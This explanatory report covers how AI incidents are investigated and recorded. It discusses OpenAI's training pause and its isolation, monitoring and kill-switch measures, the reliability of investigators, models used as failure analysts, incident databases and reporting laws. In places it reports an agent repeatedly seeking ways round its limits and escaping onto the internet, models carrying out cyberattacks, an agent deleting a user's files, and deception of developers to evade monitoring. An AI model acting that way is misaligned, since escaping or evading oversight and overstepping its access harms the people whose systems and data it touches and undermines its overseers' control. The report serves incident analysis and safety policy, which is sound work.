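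OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, added barriers in two independent layers, and decided not to resume training the model involved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the training rewards had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. This does not fit the simple explanation that this task rewarded the agent for breaking out. The new barriers limit the opportunity to break out, but they do not address why the agent kept looking for a way round its limits, which remains unclear.

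OpenAI described its revised approach on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, when the company cannot yet rely on a model's training to make it behave safely, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the changes:

- Frontier models train without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers.
- If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
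- A central control stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. If the control itself fails, output stops too.
- The company investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate.

The last of these is a sensible defence against reading near misses as successes. The faster stop addresses a weakness shown in the September timeline. If monitors again took 15 minutes to notice an escape, an automatic stop would cut the agent's time online from more than two and a half hours to about 16 minutes. Nearly all of that would be detection time, so an even faster stop would achieve little.

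The public account is not yet enough to show that the remedies work. Training resumed on 1 October, 48 days before the report. The September escape came roughly six weeks after the first pause ended. If escapes continued at about one every six weeks, there would still be a 32% chance of seeing none in 48 days. One interval is a very rough basis for a rate, but the calculation shows that 48 days without an escape would be weak evidence that the remedies work. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so outsiders could not tell which change had helped. Results from its tests of the barriers would be more informative, particularly the number of attempts, how many succeeded and which models made them.

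OpenAI has concluded from its investigations that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. Evidence from other companies supports this only in part. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed attacks by their models, but that those companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by accident. Better isolation would not have prevented an attack by a model that was meant to be online. A central stop that does not depend on each researcher's program could help in either situation, if someone or something notices the attack.

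## How far investigators agree and what biases them

A causal lesson should not depend on who investigated the incident. Safety researchers have checked this by asking several people to analyse the same accident, and the analysts agreed much less than one would hope. These studies tested methods for mapping accident causes, not process tracing, but both require similar judgements about what contributed to a failure and how one factor led to another.

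### Two ways to map an accident

AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a diagram of causes arranged in levels. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach* places the immediate precursors of the accident at the lower levels and organisational, regulatory and governmental factors at the higher ones. The analyst draws links between the causes. For the Tempe crash, the operator's downward look would go near the bottom, Uber's neglect of its video recordings above it, and Arizona's weak supervision near the top.

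STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson published in 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then looks for where control or feedback failed. Uber's phone policy was a control on its operators, and the video reviews that Uber seldom carried out were the feedback. CAST is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened.

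### Thirty analysts and one crash

The most detailed test used the Tempe crash. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained 30 people who worked in safety or related fields to use AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches causes to a network of tasks. The participants practised on a ferry disaster, then worked alone on the crash for an hour per method. They repeated the exercise four weeks later.

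The participants' task was much easier than a real investigation because the researchers gave everyone a description of the crash and its contributory factors. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors at one of eight levels each and drew the links between them. For STAMP-CAST, they matched 17 factors to a finished diagram of controls and feedback, and classified each failure.

Counting how often two analysts agree would give a flattering result, because each rejects so many options. Suppose two people place the 37 factors, and 21 end up at the same level in both analyses. There were 296 possible placements (37 × 8), and the two agree on 264 of them, or 89%, although they disagree about 16 of the 37 factors. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

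MCC = (H × R − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M)]

Here H is the number of choices both analysts made, R the number both rejected, F the number only the first made, and M the number only the second made. The coefficient is 1 when the analysts agree perfectly and 0 when their choices are unrelated. In the example, H is 21, F and M are each 16, and R is 243, so the coefficient is about 0.51.

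| Method | Different analysts (median) | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| AcciNet | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Hulme and colleagues call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong, so every result is weak to moderate. The first column covers only the second attempts of ten of the 30 participants, whom the researchers chose partly for their experience.

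People agreed least about the links between factors, the part of the task closest to causal explanation. In a typical pair of AcciMap analyses, one person had chosen the same level as the other for 57% of the factors but had drawn only 27% of the other's links. When people repeated the analysis four weeks later, they reproduced an average of 36% of their own links, and only four of the 30 reproduced 60% or more.

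STAMP-CAST's higher agreement between analysts may be partly due to its shorter list and ready-made diagram. The difference is also less certain than the study's significance test suggests. The test used 90 comparisons per method, but ten analysts form only 45 pairs, and comparing a pair in the opposite order gives the same coefficient. Each analyst also appears in nine pairs, so one unusual analyst affects nine results.

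Real investigators have to find the factors themselves, decide which matter, and draw their own diagram of the system. They can disagree at each of these steps, and Hulme and colleagues expect that their participants would have agreed less if they had drawn their own diagrams. But most participants were new to the methods and had an hour for each. An experienced team with several months might do better, though the study cannot show by how much.

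### Other tests of agreement

Published investigations show the same problem. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP overlapped by 65% in the causes they identified, and the two that used AcciMap by 38%. Across the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. With only one pair of studies per method, the gap between 65% and 38% could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The 8% is stronger evidence that the method affects the findings, although some of the disagreement may reflect different vocabulary or levels of detail. The choice of method also affected the recommendations, which were more varied and addressed more levels of the system in the STAMP studies.

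Investigators still differ when they work in teams. In a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long, summarised by Hulme and colleagues, three teams used AcciMap to analyse a hospital case in which the wrong patient underwent a heart procedure. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They were more consistent about events close to the patient than about organisational factors. The only link all three drew was the obvious one, from the misidentification to the procedure.

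In a thesis, Branford tested AcciMap with several analysts and found that some discrepancies between their results made no difference to the meaning, and that a better procedure could have prevented others. The rest were significant and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis require subjective judgement.

Even if investigators agreed, they could all be wrong, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' analyses with one by experts, and all three methods again gave unsatisfactory results, though this test assumes that the experts were right.

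### Is process tracing more reliable?

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of process tracing, with several analysts working independently through the same case file. The closest thing is reanalysis of published evidence. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* reanalyses two studies of climate politics and finds that the evidence largely supports the original argument in only one of them.

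The study that fared worse asked why large oil companies had backed moderate climate policies. It concluded that they expected a carbon price to help their natural gas compete with coal, and that they were probably not trying to head off tougher rules. The reanalysis found three pieces of evidence for the first explanation, totalling 14 decibels, and one for the second, worth 12. The difference of 2 decibels favours the first explanation by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Because earlier research had favoured the second explanation, the reanalysis slightly favoured it overall.

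The largest disagreement was over some companies' support for an American carbon tax. The proposal would also have replaced federal regulations and protected the companies from lawsuits over past emissions. The original study found no compelling evidence that the companies were hedging against tougher rules, but the reanalysis treated their support for this package as moderately strong evidence that they were. Some of the remaining uncertainty arose because the hypothesis did not specify whether tougher rules had to be under debate at the time or only possible later.

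Two reanalyses by advocates of one method show that careful people can read the same facts differently, but they cannot show how often process tracers disagree. The order of the evidence can also affect how people read it, as the Chilean tax case showed.

Process tracers will probably agree more often when the question is narrow and the records are good. Two people who read the touch log from the Tempe car should both conclude that the operator did not tap the tablet, but they may well disagree about whether weak supervision led her to look away. The hospital teams' results fit this pattern, so a report should state its confidence in each link of the explanation separately.

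### What distorts an investigation

Investigators can also agree because they share a bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events with several possible outcomes. Those who were told which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. After an agent uses an unprotected password file to delete a database, the file looks like an obvious danger. The investigator should ask how many similar files the company had, and what would have made this one stand out beforehand.

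Outcome bias affects judgements about the quality of a decision. In Dillon and Tinsley's space-mission experiment, failure alone lowered participants' ratings of the manager. Investigators who make this error will criticise a company that lost its data and overlook another that used the same settings but was lucky.

Investigators may also stop tracing causes too early. Every cause has earlier causes, so they have to stop somewhere, and it is tempting to stop at one they know how to fix. This could explain the weak remedies in hospital investigations, because retraining a nurse is easier than redesigning a ward. But the investigators may have understood the deeper causes and lacked the money or authority to address them. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing the causes in their analyses with the remedies they recommended.

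The method can limit what an investigator finds. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* and judged that only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level from equipment to government. Older methods, such as fault trees, break an accident into a sequence of events and tend to direct attention to faulty parts and human error. An analyst who used only a fault tree could easily miss Arizona's role.

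Stanton and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. They recommended AcciMap, but took two of their four sets of criteria from Rasmussen's theory of accidents, on which AcciMap is also based. They acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on the theoretical criteria is perhaps no surprise.

Another common fault is considering only one explanation. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* examined 56 relevant articles published since 2015 in two leading journals of environmental politics. Only ten included some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none compared how likely the evidence was under each explanation.

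Another problem with AI incidents is that the developer often investigates itself. It knows the system best and holds the records, but it also has a stake in the conclusions. Even without lying, it can influence the findings by choosing which period to examine, which experiments to run and which details to publish. OpenAI's choice of dates for the Hugging Face review and xAI's omission of failure rates from its account of Grok's posts make the companies' conclusions harder to check, though they don't prove those conclusions wrong.

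Experiments on individual judgement cannot measure this institutional bias. A better test would have a developer and an outside group investigate the same incident without seeing each other's work. The Hugging Face investigations came fairly close to this, but the outsiders depended on transcripts from OpenAI.

### Language models as incident analysts

Language models can read far more incident reports than people can, and they have no career interests that could bias their findings. Researchers have tested them on classifying incidents and on finding the step at which an agent went wrong.

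MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from reports, using five schemes. The reviewers then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which MIT used to score eight models.

The reviewers themselves did not agree very well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on three of the five schemes. But on the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level on all five schemes.

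This is less impressive than it sounds, because MIT compared the models with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the right label 80% of the time. Both will be right 64% of the time, and they will choose the same wrong label at most 4% of the time, so they will agree at most 68% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time would then beat the human baseline, despite being less accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model and each reviewer with labels from a separate panel.

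MIT also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used to score the result, and it asked Opus 4.6 to propose the changes. With so few incidents, changing one label moves some scores by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. Consistency makes a database easier to use, but a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. The labels also don't explain an incident, because MIT's "causal" scheme records details such as the stage of the AI system's life that the harm came from and whether it was intentional, but not the chain of events.

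Finding the failing step is closer to causal investigation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this step as the earliest one whose error causes the system to fail. Researchers score a model on whether it names the right step and, as a looser test, the right agent.

The second score can make a model look much better than the first does. Suppose a run has 30 steps, any of which is equally likely to be the failing one, and one agent took 15 of them. A program that always names that agent will identify the right agent half the time. If it also picks one of that agent's steps at random, it will find the failing step only once in 30 attempts on average.

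*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models located the step very poorly on Who&When, an early benchmark for this task. Newer models may do better, but scores depend on how a benchmark counts success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, reports one score for exact matches and another that also accepts nearby steps. If a test allowed an error of two steps in a ten-step run, always answering "step 5" would be right half the time.

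There may also be more than one defensible answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several failure-inducing steps and also scores the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 acts as the judge, and two other judge models ranked the systems in much the same order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the three is the judge, but all three might score a fluent explanation above a correct one.

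Most of these scores depend on human labels, and to label a step as the cause of a failure is to make a counterfactual claim. Investigators who can re-run the system should treat the model's answer as a suggestion and test it, as Canale and Soulis did with their repairs and placebo runs. A method called AgentRx makes such suggestions easier to check. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, one model writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy, the method checks every step against them, and a second model uses the results to find the fault. A person can then see which condition the faulty step broke.

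### Which remedies help

Experiments give little support to Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a CIA technique that is the best-known way of using a table of rival explanations to guard against bias. The analyst lists hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to use this technique or no set technique. In each of six cases, participants judged two hypotheses about a suspect from a criminal record and statements by two informants.

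The technique did not help. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, answered equivalent cases differently, and changed their minds too little in response to evidence. Those who used the table also tended to count neutral evidence in favour of whichever hypothesis it mentioned. The participants were not professional analysts, and the test measured the coherence of their judgements, not their accuracy. But Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts who used the technique were less coherent and slightly less accurate than those who did not.

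One reason may be that "consistent" is vague. An analyst can mark evidence as consistent with two explanations without asking which makes it more probable. Brief training in making that comparison looks more promising. In another experiment they cite, only 53% of intelligence analysts always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After a short course in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. This is a modest skill, and the training did not make them experts in weighing a complicated case.

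Who writes the advance predictions matters. An engineer who understands the system but has not seen the logs could write them, though even they would know that the failure had happened.

A second analyst is useful if both people record their conclusions before they talk. How they then resolve their differences also matters. Suppose a failure has ten real causal links, and each analyst finds six of them and adds four mistaken ones. If they work independently and make different mistakes, a merged list will contain on average 8.4 real links and eight mistaken ones. A list of only the links they share will contain no mistakes but, on average, only 3.6 real links. It is better to look for evidence that would settle each disagreement than to rely on either list.

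The second analyst should also work from the original records. Two analysts who read only the developer's summary may agree because it left out the details they would have disagreed about.

A team can also name an advocate for each rival explanation, so that someone has a reason to look for evidence that would support it. The case for this remedy rests more on common sense than on trials with incident investigators. An advocate may defend a weak explanation for too long or argue half-heartedly. To limit both risks, each advocate should state at the start what evidence would make them abandon their explanation, and the person who makes the final judgement should not be an advocate.

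Publishing the evidence is the best protection against a bias that the whole team shares. The reanalysis of the oil companies was possible because the original article quoted letters and company statements and cited its sources. The article had apparently attributed one detail that would have strengthened its argument to a letter from Exxon, but the reanalysts could not find that detail when they checked. For an AI incident, the equivalent evidence would be the relevant log entries, the exact instructions and the number of re-runs under each condition. A company may have good reasons to withhold some of this, such as its customers' privacy or a flaw that attackers could still use. It can then give an outside group full access and let it publish its own conclusions, along with a list of what it asked for and did not get.

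## What an incident database must record

An investigator who wants to compare an AI failure with others will usually start with a public incident database. These databases show what kinds of failure happen and where to read about them, but their entries seldom contain enough evidence to establish a cause. New reporting laws will supply only part of the missing evidence.

### What the main collections hold

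McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies lacked the shared memory of failures that aviation has. The database's editors group published reports, mostly news stories, into numbered incidents. The incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The database holds many more reports than incidents because several reports often cover the same event. *Funding the AIID*, a January 2026 post from the AI Incident Database, put the number of reports at over 5,000.

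The OECD's collection is about ten times larger. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, from which the monitor analyses about 1,000 events related to AI. Language models sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The overview gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor had listed about 17,629 eight weeks before the November count, so it actually grew by about 23 a day.

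The AIAAIC Repository covers controversies as well as incidents. It began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and editors review each one. An undated description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* puts the repository at more than 1,000 entries, but the current number is probably much higher.

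The fourth collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Arcola AI built and runs the language-model system that sorts them into categories. An investigator who finds the same event in both collections therefore has only one source.

None of these totals measures how often AI causes harm. Atherton (2026) makes this point in *AI Incident Roundup* about the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. About 15 of them concern Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The database added the next 210 incident numbers in about three and a half months. This pace is slightly faster, but it could reflect more editing rather than more harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*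 warns that totals for past years also keep changing as editors add older cases.

### Why they are better at finding cases than explaining them

The collections work well for rough sorting. For example, OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are getting a larger share of coverage. The collections also help investigators find similar failures. Someone studying the deleted customer database could find the case of William Baude, a law professor. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes and a syllabus during a routine editing task. Baude later recovered the files.

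The monitor's entry on this case shows how little such a record can help explain an incident. It attributes the loss to a malfunction and mentions the risk of giving AI systems broad access to files. A language model wrote both of these causal claims from press coverage. The entry omits Baude's request, the command Claude ran and the permissions it had, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude misread a clear instruction or followed an ambiguous one. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually lack such material because it may be sensitive.

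News coverage also comes too early. The OECD's system writes an entry's summary when it adds the event, using three articles from prominent outlets, and it attaches further articles for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. The NTSB took 20 months to explain the Tempe crash, so its findings might have appeared in this system as a new event while the original entry kept its first summary.

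Several reports of one incident may add little evidence beyond the first. When Paeth and colleagues described the AI Incident Database, it held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. If all four reports of an incident repeat the same company statement, they provide only one piece of evidence.

Sometimes even the people affected by an incident cannot identify the AI system involved. In mid-November, the latest entry in the AI Incident Database concerned Trajectory Labs, a firm whose AI agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during safety tests. Epoch published an account but named no models, because it had not verified which ones were involved. Without that information, nobody can compare the event with other uses of the same model.

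Incident collections contain few near misses because events that harm nobody seldom make the news. The OECD's "hazards" are a poor substitute because many are not events in which something nearly went wrong. In November 2026 they included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components and a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs. An investigator who treated all hazards as near misses would be comparing failures with policy news. The collections also omit uses that went well, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

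It can be unclear what counts as one case. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts entered use, and some of the harm continued after the accusations, as when authorities took children into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The choice matters for causal analysis because thousands of accusations involving the same algorithm are not independent tests of what caused them.

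Many entries also involve no malfunction. MIT's tracker lists about half of the reported incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. When a fraudster uses voice-cloning software, the software does what the fraudster wants, so there is no technical fault to find. An investigator could still ask why the software's developer or the victim's bank did not stop the fraud.

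### Labels for causes

The AI Incident Database lets researchers add their own classifications, called taxonomies. The main one for technical causes is Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). An annotator records what the system was for, such as face recognition, the technology it used, such as a transformer, and the technical failure that may have caused the harm, such as unrepresentative training data. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and saves the supporting passage and their reasons, so that others can review the label and upgrade or downgrade it.

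Labeling causes as "known" or "potential" is a sensible way to handle press reports, because it separates what a source established from what an expert suspects. But "potential" covers everything from a strong suspicion to a bare possibility. Suppose annotators label 100 incidents, and unrepresentative data is a known cause in 10 and a potential cause in another 40. If all the known labels are right and nobody missed a case, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 50. A chart that added the two labels together would present the maximum, 50, as the actual number.

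A label also leaves out the comparison that a causal claim depends on. When an incident has two possible causes, the labels don't show which one the evidence favours or what evidence would distinguish them. The saved passages help only if the journalist asked the right questions.

GMF covers only technical failures, so it would leave out Uber's failure to check its operators. Aviation investigators use a broader scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Ezell and colleagues list its four levels as organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. The scheme would cover both the Tempe operator's looking down and Uber's neglect of video reviews.

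Coverage is also limited. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied GMF to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no taxonomy covered all of it. Both groups accept that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues see less harm in competing taxonomies than in competing legal definitions, because a database can use several taxonomies at once, but a company has to know whether it must file a report.

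### What reporting rules ask

Laws can provide access to evidence that journalists cannot get. The table compares three laws with the OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary benchmark. Most details come from Sidhu and colleagues, but the New York deadline and starting date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for reporting | Near misses |
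|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 as adopted; later dates proposed | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |
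| OECD common framework | Voluntary | None | Outside its definition of an incident |

The European date may have changed. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. Providers should check which date now applies.

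California's law for large AI developers comes closest to requiring reports of near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law's other triggers require actual harm, so an agent that escaped isolation and hurt nobody, as OpenAI's apparently did in September 2026, would be reportable only if it had also deceived the company in this way. New York at first planned to require reports based on much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but its final law adopts California's definition.

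All three laws would probably not cover the deletion of the customer database. Nobody was injured, no catastrophic risk materialised, and the EU is unlikely to treat an ordinary coding agent as high-risk.

The rules also differ in how they treat causes. The European Commission's template begins with the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework records at the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and includes categories such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. SB 53 requires a short description of the event and the reasons it qualifies, but no causal analysis.

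The Commission's staged approach suits how investigations work. Fifteen days after an incident, a company can usually say what happened and preserve the records, but someone filing a report who has to choose a cause from a list that early may choose the most familiar one. Open questions may get uninformative answers, though, unless someone follows them up.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to provide the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". Commenting on the third draft, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what evidence to use. A company could satisfy the wording by giving a single plausible explanation.

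### A record for causal analysis

Sidhu and colleagues propose a better form. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did in one box, without causal explanations, and then list suspected factors in another. The form also covers the model's version and configuration. However, the form for initial and follow-up reports has no fields for rival explanations, evidence against the suspected cause, preserved material, uneventful cases or amount of use, all of which the methods need.

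The next table adds them, using an accident in Toyooka, Japan. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service, a self-driving bus carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The facts come from the city's notice in the AI Incident Database, which describes the cause as unknown. The three explanations and the requests for evidence are suggestions for an investigator, not findings.

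| Field | Method it serves | Toyooka entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome as a contrast | All of them | The bus hit the wall rather than passing an oncoming vehicle without contact |
| Sourced timeline | Process tracing | 11:31 a.m.: the bus detects a large oncoming vehicle, swerves left and hits the wall. Source: city notice. Confidence: medium |
| Rivals considered | Process tracing, Bayesian weighing | None published. To test: (1) the software misjudged the distance to the wall; (2) it judged correctly but planned too narrow a gap; (3) the bus strayed from the planned path |
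| Evidence for and against each | Process tracing, Bayesian weighing | None published. Compare the measured distance with the true one, and the planned path with the actual one |
| System version and configuration | Counterfactual analysis, scope conditions | a2z ROii bus; software version unknown |
| Preserved material | Re-runs | Unknown. Request sensor recordings, map, settings and a copy of the software |
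| Matched negative cases | Small-n comparison | Request data on other large vehicles that the bus passed safely on the same road |
| Amount of use | General claims, failure rates | First day of service; number of trips and encounters unknown |
| Revisions | All of them | Mid-November: cause under investigation |

The public notice gives the outcome, a one-line timeline and the make of the bus, while the operator and the manufacturer hold almost everything else. Writing down three explanations still shows what to ask them for. For example, if the log contains the correct distance to the wall and a planned path that nearly touches it, the second explanation becomes much more likely and the first much less likely.

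An incident database should record why a field is empty. The evidence may never have existed, or someone may have lost it, withheld it or not yet looked for it. The reason matters because missing evidence counts against an explanation only if a proper search would have found it.

The database should measure use by counting opportunities for the failure. For the bus, that means meetings with large vehicles on narrow roads rather than kilometres driven. Suppose the same model of bus had met 400 such vehicles across all its routes and hit a wall once. The 95% confidence interval for its collision rate would run from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72, too wide to be of much use. If the logs also showed that it had come within ten centimetres of a wall 20 times, the near-miss rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. That is precise enough to show whether a software update had greatly reduced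 near misses, though fewer near misses would mean fewer collisions only if the two have the same cause.

The record should also give the rule used to choose negative cases, since a company could otherwise pick only comparisons that support its explanation. The bus's encounters with other large vehicles on its first morning would be a good start, because the bus, its software and much of the road would be the same.

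The revision field should keep dated versions of the whole record, not just the timeline, so that readers can also see which explanations investigators dropped.

### Privacy, secrecy, liability and cost

The most useful records are often the hardest to share. An agent's log may contain a patient's medical questions or a company's contracts. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. System prompts and software may be trade secrets, and a full account of an attack can help others repeat it.

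Tiered access answers much of this objection. The public could see the outcome, the rival explanations and a summary of the evidence for each. Approved researchers could read edited logs, and official investigators could examine the originals and re-run the system on the company's premises. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the software, which is a short code computed from the files that would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders could then confirm that the investigators had tested the right version without seeing the software. Most readers would still have to trust people whose evidence they can't check.

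Liability is a harder problem. McGregor argues that companies understand their failures best but have good reason not to write them down, because plaintiffs can obtain the records. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that do not increase the company's liability.

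Reducing an incident to a product requirement may make one company's product safer, but it removes most of what others could learn. Readers of a requirement such as "ask for confirmation before deleting a database" cannot tell which other explanations the engineers considered or whether a confirmation step would have prevented the loss.

Confidential reporting preserves more evidence. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's commentary on an AI incident reporting system called SAFE, recommends keeping reports confidential and making lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. People harmed by AI may object that such a system hides evidence they need to prove their case. A law could partly meet that objection by protecting the company's own analysis while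 leaving the original logs available to courts.

Careful companies can also benefit from disclosure. McGregor told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. But McGregor expects a political fight over any system that could increase companies' liability, and recommends that governments start with security incidents, which they already have experience collecting reports on. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and prepare for federal reporting.

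Finally, a full record takes a lot of work, and some companies may not yet have the staff to produce one. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published policies of 11 developers, and only about half described a dedicated system for responding to and investigating incidents. Requiring the whole table for every minor failure would encourage people to fill it with guesses. Limiting reports to the worst cases would reduce the work but leave out near misses and small harms that add up.

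Effort would be better spent on a short form for every event and a full investigation of a few. The short forms could come from several sources. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) similarly argues for also supporting voluntary reports from the public. Investigators would then take the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest, since the most serious cases may have unusual causes.

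Suppose an agency receives 3,000 short reports in a year and fully investigates 30 of them at random. If excessive permissions contributed to nine, the agency could estimate that they contributed to 30% of the reported events, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%. If another cause appeared in none of the 30, it could still have contributed to almost 10% of the reported events. These estimates are rough and apply only to reported events, but they would be based on causes that investigators had tested against rival explanations rather than on labels taken from first accounts.
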